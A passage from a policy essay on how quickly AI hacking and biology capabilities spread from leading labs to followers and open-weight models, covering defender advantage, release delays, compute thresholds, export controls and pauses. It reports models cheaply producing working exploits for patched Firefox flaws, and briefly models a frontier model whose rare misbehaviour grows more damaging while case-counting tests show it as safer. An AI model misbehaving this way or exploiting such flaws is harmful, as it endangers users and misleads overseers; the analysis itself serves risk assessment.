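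Some evidence supports the more favourable case. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. The earlier tools seem to have found nearly everything the better model could have found, so an attacker with a weaker model would probably have little luck with curl, although most software gets far less attention.

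Pilz and colleagues expect the defenders' advantage to be largest against individuals and smaller against states, which can train their own models. Published weights largely remove that difference in model quality. An individual who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same model as Moonshot, and differs mainly in how many copies they can afford to run.

**The number of copies.** Heim and Pilz point out that a leader can use its stock of chips to run more copies of its model, even when rivals' models are about equally good. But weaker models are often much cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, a defender with $100 million could make about 1.2 million attempts with Opus, only 14 times the 84,000 that an attacker with $100,000 could make with V4 Pro.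 V4 Pro did much worse on these networks, so its attempts are worth less, but its lower price matters a great deal for flaws that a weak model can find.

Fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the time between a developer publishing a fix and users getting it. Within that time, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

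This result makes it less likely that a better model is enough to protect users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing and considered it as good as elite security researchers. In the experiment, the defenders had already found the flaws and written the fixes, but finding the flaws first didn't help users who were still waiting for the fixes. Getting fixes to users faster would help more here than a stronger model. Fast delivery is easier for a browser, which can update itself, than for hospital equipment.

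Defensive systems may also need unusual permissions. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that has to enter sensitive networks and act without waiting for human approval, which creates risks of its own. Protecting people from manipulation by AI could require reading their private messages. Leaders may have little commercial reason to build such systems, so governments might have to pay for them and decide what they may do.

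In biology, the balance could be much worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. A cure also needs trials and manufacturing, which better models speed up only partly. Preparation therefore relies more on controlling physical inputs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting access to laboratory equipment.

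### Harms at a threshold and harms that depend on relative strength

Some dangerous capabilities have a natural maximum. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a model can largely enable some harms once it crosses a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Further improvement adds little to the danger. Even if the leader's model is far better by the time other models cross that threshold, its lead offers no protection unless the leader has used the model to build a defence.

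Other harms depend on how the attacker compares with the defender, or have no natural maximum. Fogelson and colleagues mention the speed of an attack, the number of targets and the ability to adapt to active defenders. Suppose that attacks on a well-defended network follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the defender's system stays ten times as strong as the attacker's. An attack then succeeds 9% of the time, however capable both systems become. The defender's protection lasts as long as its lead does, although an attacker who tries a thousand such networks still gets into about 90 of them.

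Hacking belongs to both groups. Breaking into a browser through a flaw that has no published fix is close to a threshold harm. Breaking into a network whose defenders notice and respond depends more on relative strength. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so matching Mythos 5 on them is better evidence about threshold harms than about harms that depend on relative strength.

Frontier models can themselves be dangerous, and in that case being ahead does not protect the leader. Fogelson and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves in a share ε of cases, where the damage per case grows by a factor r each year, so expected harm after t years is ε·rᵗ. If misbehaviour becomes half as frequent each year but each case does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by 50% a year, even though every test that counts cases would show the model becoming safer.

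### Testing, sharing and release

Since leaders usually encounter a capability first, Pilz and colleagues want them to test their models for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what they find. Governments can then judge how soon these capabilities will spread and prepare. Pilz and colleagues also recommend giving outside researchers secure access to the models, because nobody can work out whether a capability favours attack or defence without experimenting with it.

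This happened to some extent in 2026. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, and AISI tested the model. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. The critical period is about seven months, so a few months of argument use up much of it.

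Release decisions have a more direct effect. A leader that restricts its model prevents immediate misuse, but followers continue to catch up, so the restriction only delays misuse until one of them releases a similar model. How long that developer holds back determines the length of the critical period. Z.ai's two-week delay added about a tenth to the time between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3. Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas a company that sells access can withdraw the model.

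Policymakers have so far focused more on the discovery of dangerous capabilities than on their spread. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Fixed compute thresholds

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the size of a training run as a sometimes useful proxy for risk.

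As algorithms improve, models trained with just under a fixed compute threshold become more capable. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP after five years is as capable as one that would have taken 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. Cheaper chips and larger budgets also bring more developers above the threshold, so the rule covers more models even as those below it become more capable.

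Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A regulator watching the frontier can raise its compute threshold every year and still have only a few companies to supervise. But to prevent a fixed dangerous capability, it would have to lower the threshold, from 10²⁵ FLOP in year zero to 5.8 × 10²² FLOP by year five. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, the cost of a training run at the threshold would fall from $100 million to about $108,000 over that period, and the regulator would have to supervise everyone who could spend that much.

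Thresholds for pre-training compute also miss improvements from later training. GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 through later training on the same base model, so both models would fall on the same side of such a threshold. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that rules may have to cover later training and the compute used to run models. A specialised model like AlphaFold is also a hundred thousand times below the EU compute threshold.

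### Export controls

Fogelson and colleagues argue that export controls on chips can preserve a lasting gap where performance matters and has no upper limit. For capabilities with a maximum or a threshold, they argue that the controls only delay restricted developers, as long as those developers' effective compute keeps growing.

The lag formula gives an idea of the delay. If controls cut a developer's compute to a tenth and everything else stays the same, the developer still reaches any given capability, but about 1.7 years later. If the controls instead stop it from benefiting from better chips at all, its effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year instead of 3.92-fold, and it still reaches each capability, but the wait is a third longer.

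A delay of 1.7 years would have helped a lot in the cyber case, since it is more than twice the estimated critical period. But chip controls don't stop a developer from distilling a leader's model, and they can't recall published weights. They also have to cover every developer that would release the capability. If Chinese companies fell further behind, an American or European company might publish a comparable model first.

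China has proposed its own export controls. Draft rules from October would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that find security flaws, Baptista reports. If the final rules treat the publication of weights as an export, they could lengthen the critical period more directly than American chip controls do.

### Why a pause by leaders gets weaker

If leaders discover something too dangerous to develop further, they could agree to stop. Pilz and colleagues think such a pause is likely to work only while few developers have access to the capability. Efficiency keeps improving, so developers outside the agreement reach the point where the leaders stopped and can go beyond it.

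Suppose that one developer can spend $1 billion on a training run, ten can spend $100 million and a hundred can spend $10 million. If a dangerous capability initially requires a $1 billion run, a pause needs the agreement of only one company at the start. As the capability becomes cheaper to reach, a pause needs the agreement of eleven companies after 1.7 years and 111 after 3.4 years, assuming constant budgets. If the smaller developers increase their budgets 3.57-fold a year, the ten that started with $100 million reach the capability after only ten months.

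This probably overstates how fast a pause would weaken, because the leaders do much of the research that makes training more efficient, and followers couldn't distil models that the leaders never trained. A pause before a discovery also delays the start of the critical period, which a restricted release can't do. But the leaders' performance advantage shrinks during the pause, which reduces their ability to defend against other people's models. A long pause would therefore have to include followers, and governments would need a way to check on them.

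Algorithmic progress and distributed training also make AI agreements harder to verify, and Scher and Thiergart count both among the core difficulties. Inspectors who look only at the biggest data centres could miss a large training run spread over several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. As algorithms improve, even smaller sites become important. Scher and Thiergart still think governments could probably verify many agreements, given enough political will and physical access to the chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips.

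### The case for wide access

The restrictions also have drawbacks, including for the people they are supposed to protect. Everyone outside Glasswing had to wait for a general release or use an open model. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. Security teams in China working with Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SemiAnalysis. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

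AISI adds that organisations can run an open model without sending sensitive data to its developer, and that the developer can't change it or take it away. Some safety research also requires access to a model's weights. Fogelson and colleagues warn that if only a few companies or states control the best models, they can dictate who may use them and for what. Wide access may also make AI safer if many well-behaved systems can together contain a few bad ones, but not if a single bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

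Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the risk assessment organisation SaferAI, finds this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on speed, but that doesn't mean models that can hack should never be published. A model becomes less dangerous to release as defenders fix flaws and the fixes reach users, so a delay of some months can be far more useful for software than for biology. Z.ai allowed two weeks, which is very little time to fix flaws and get the fixes to users.
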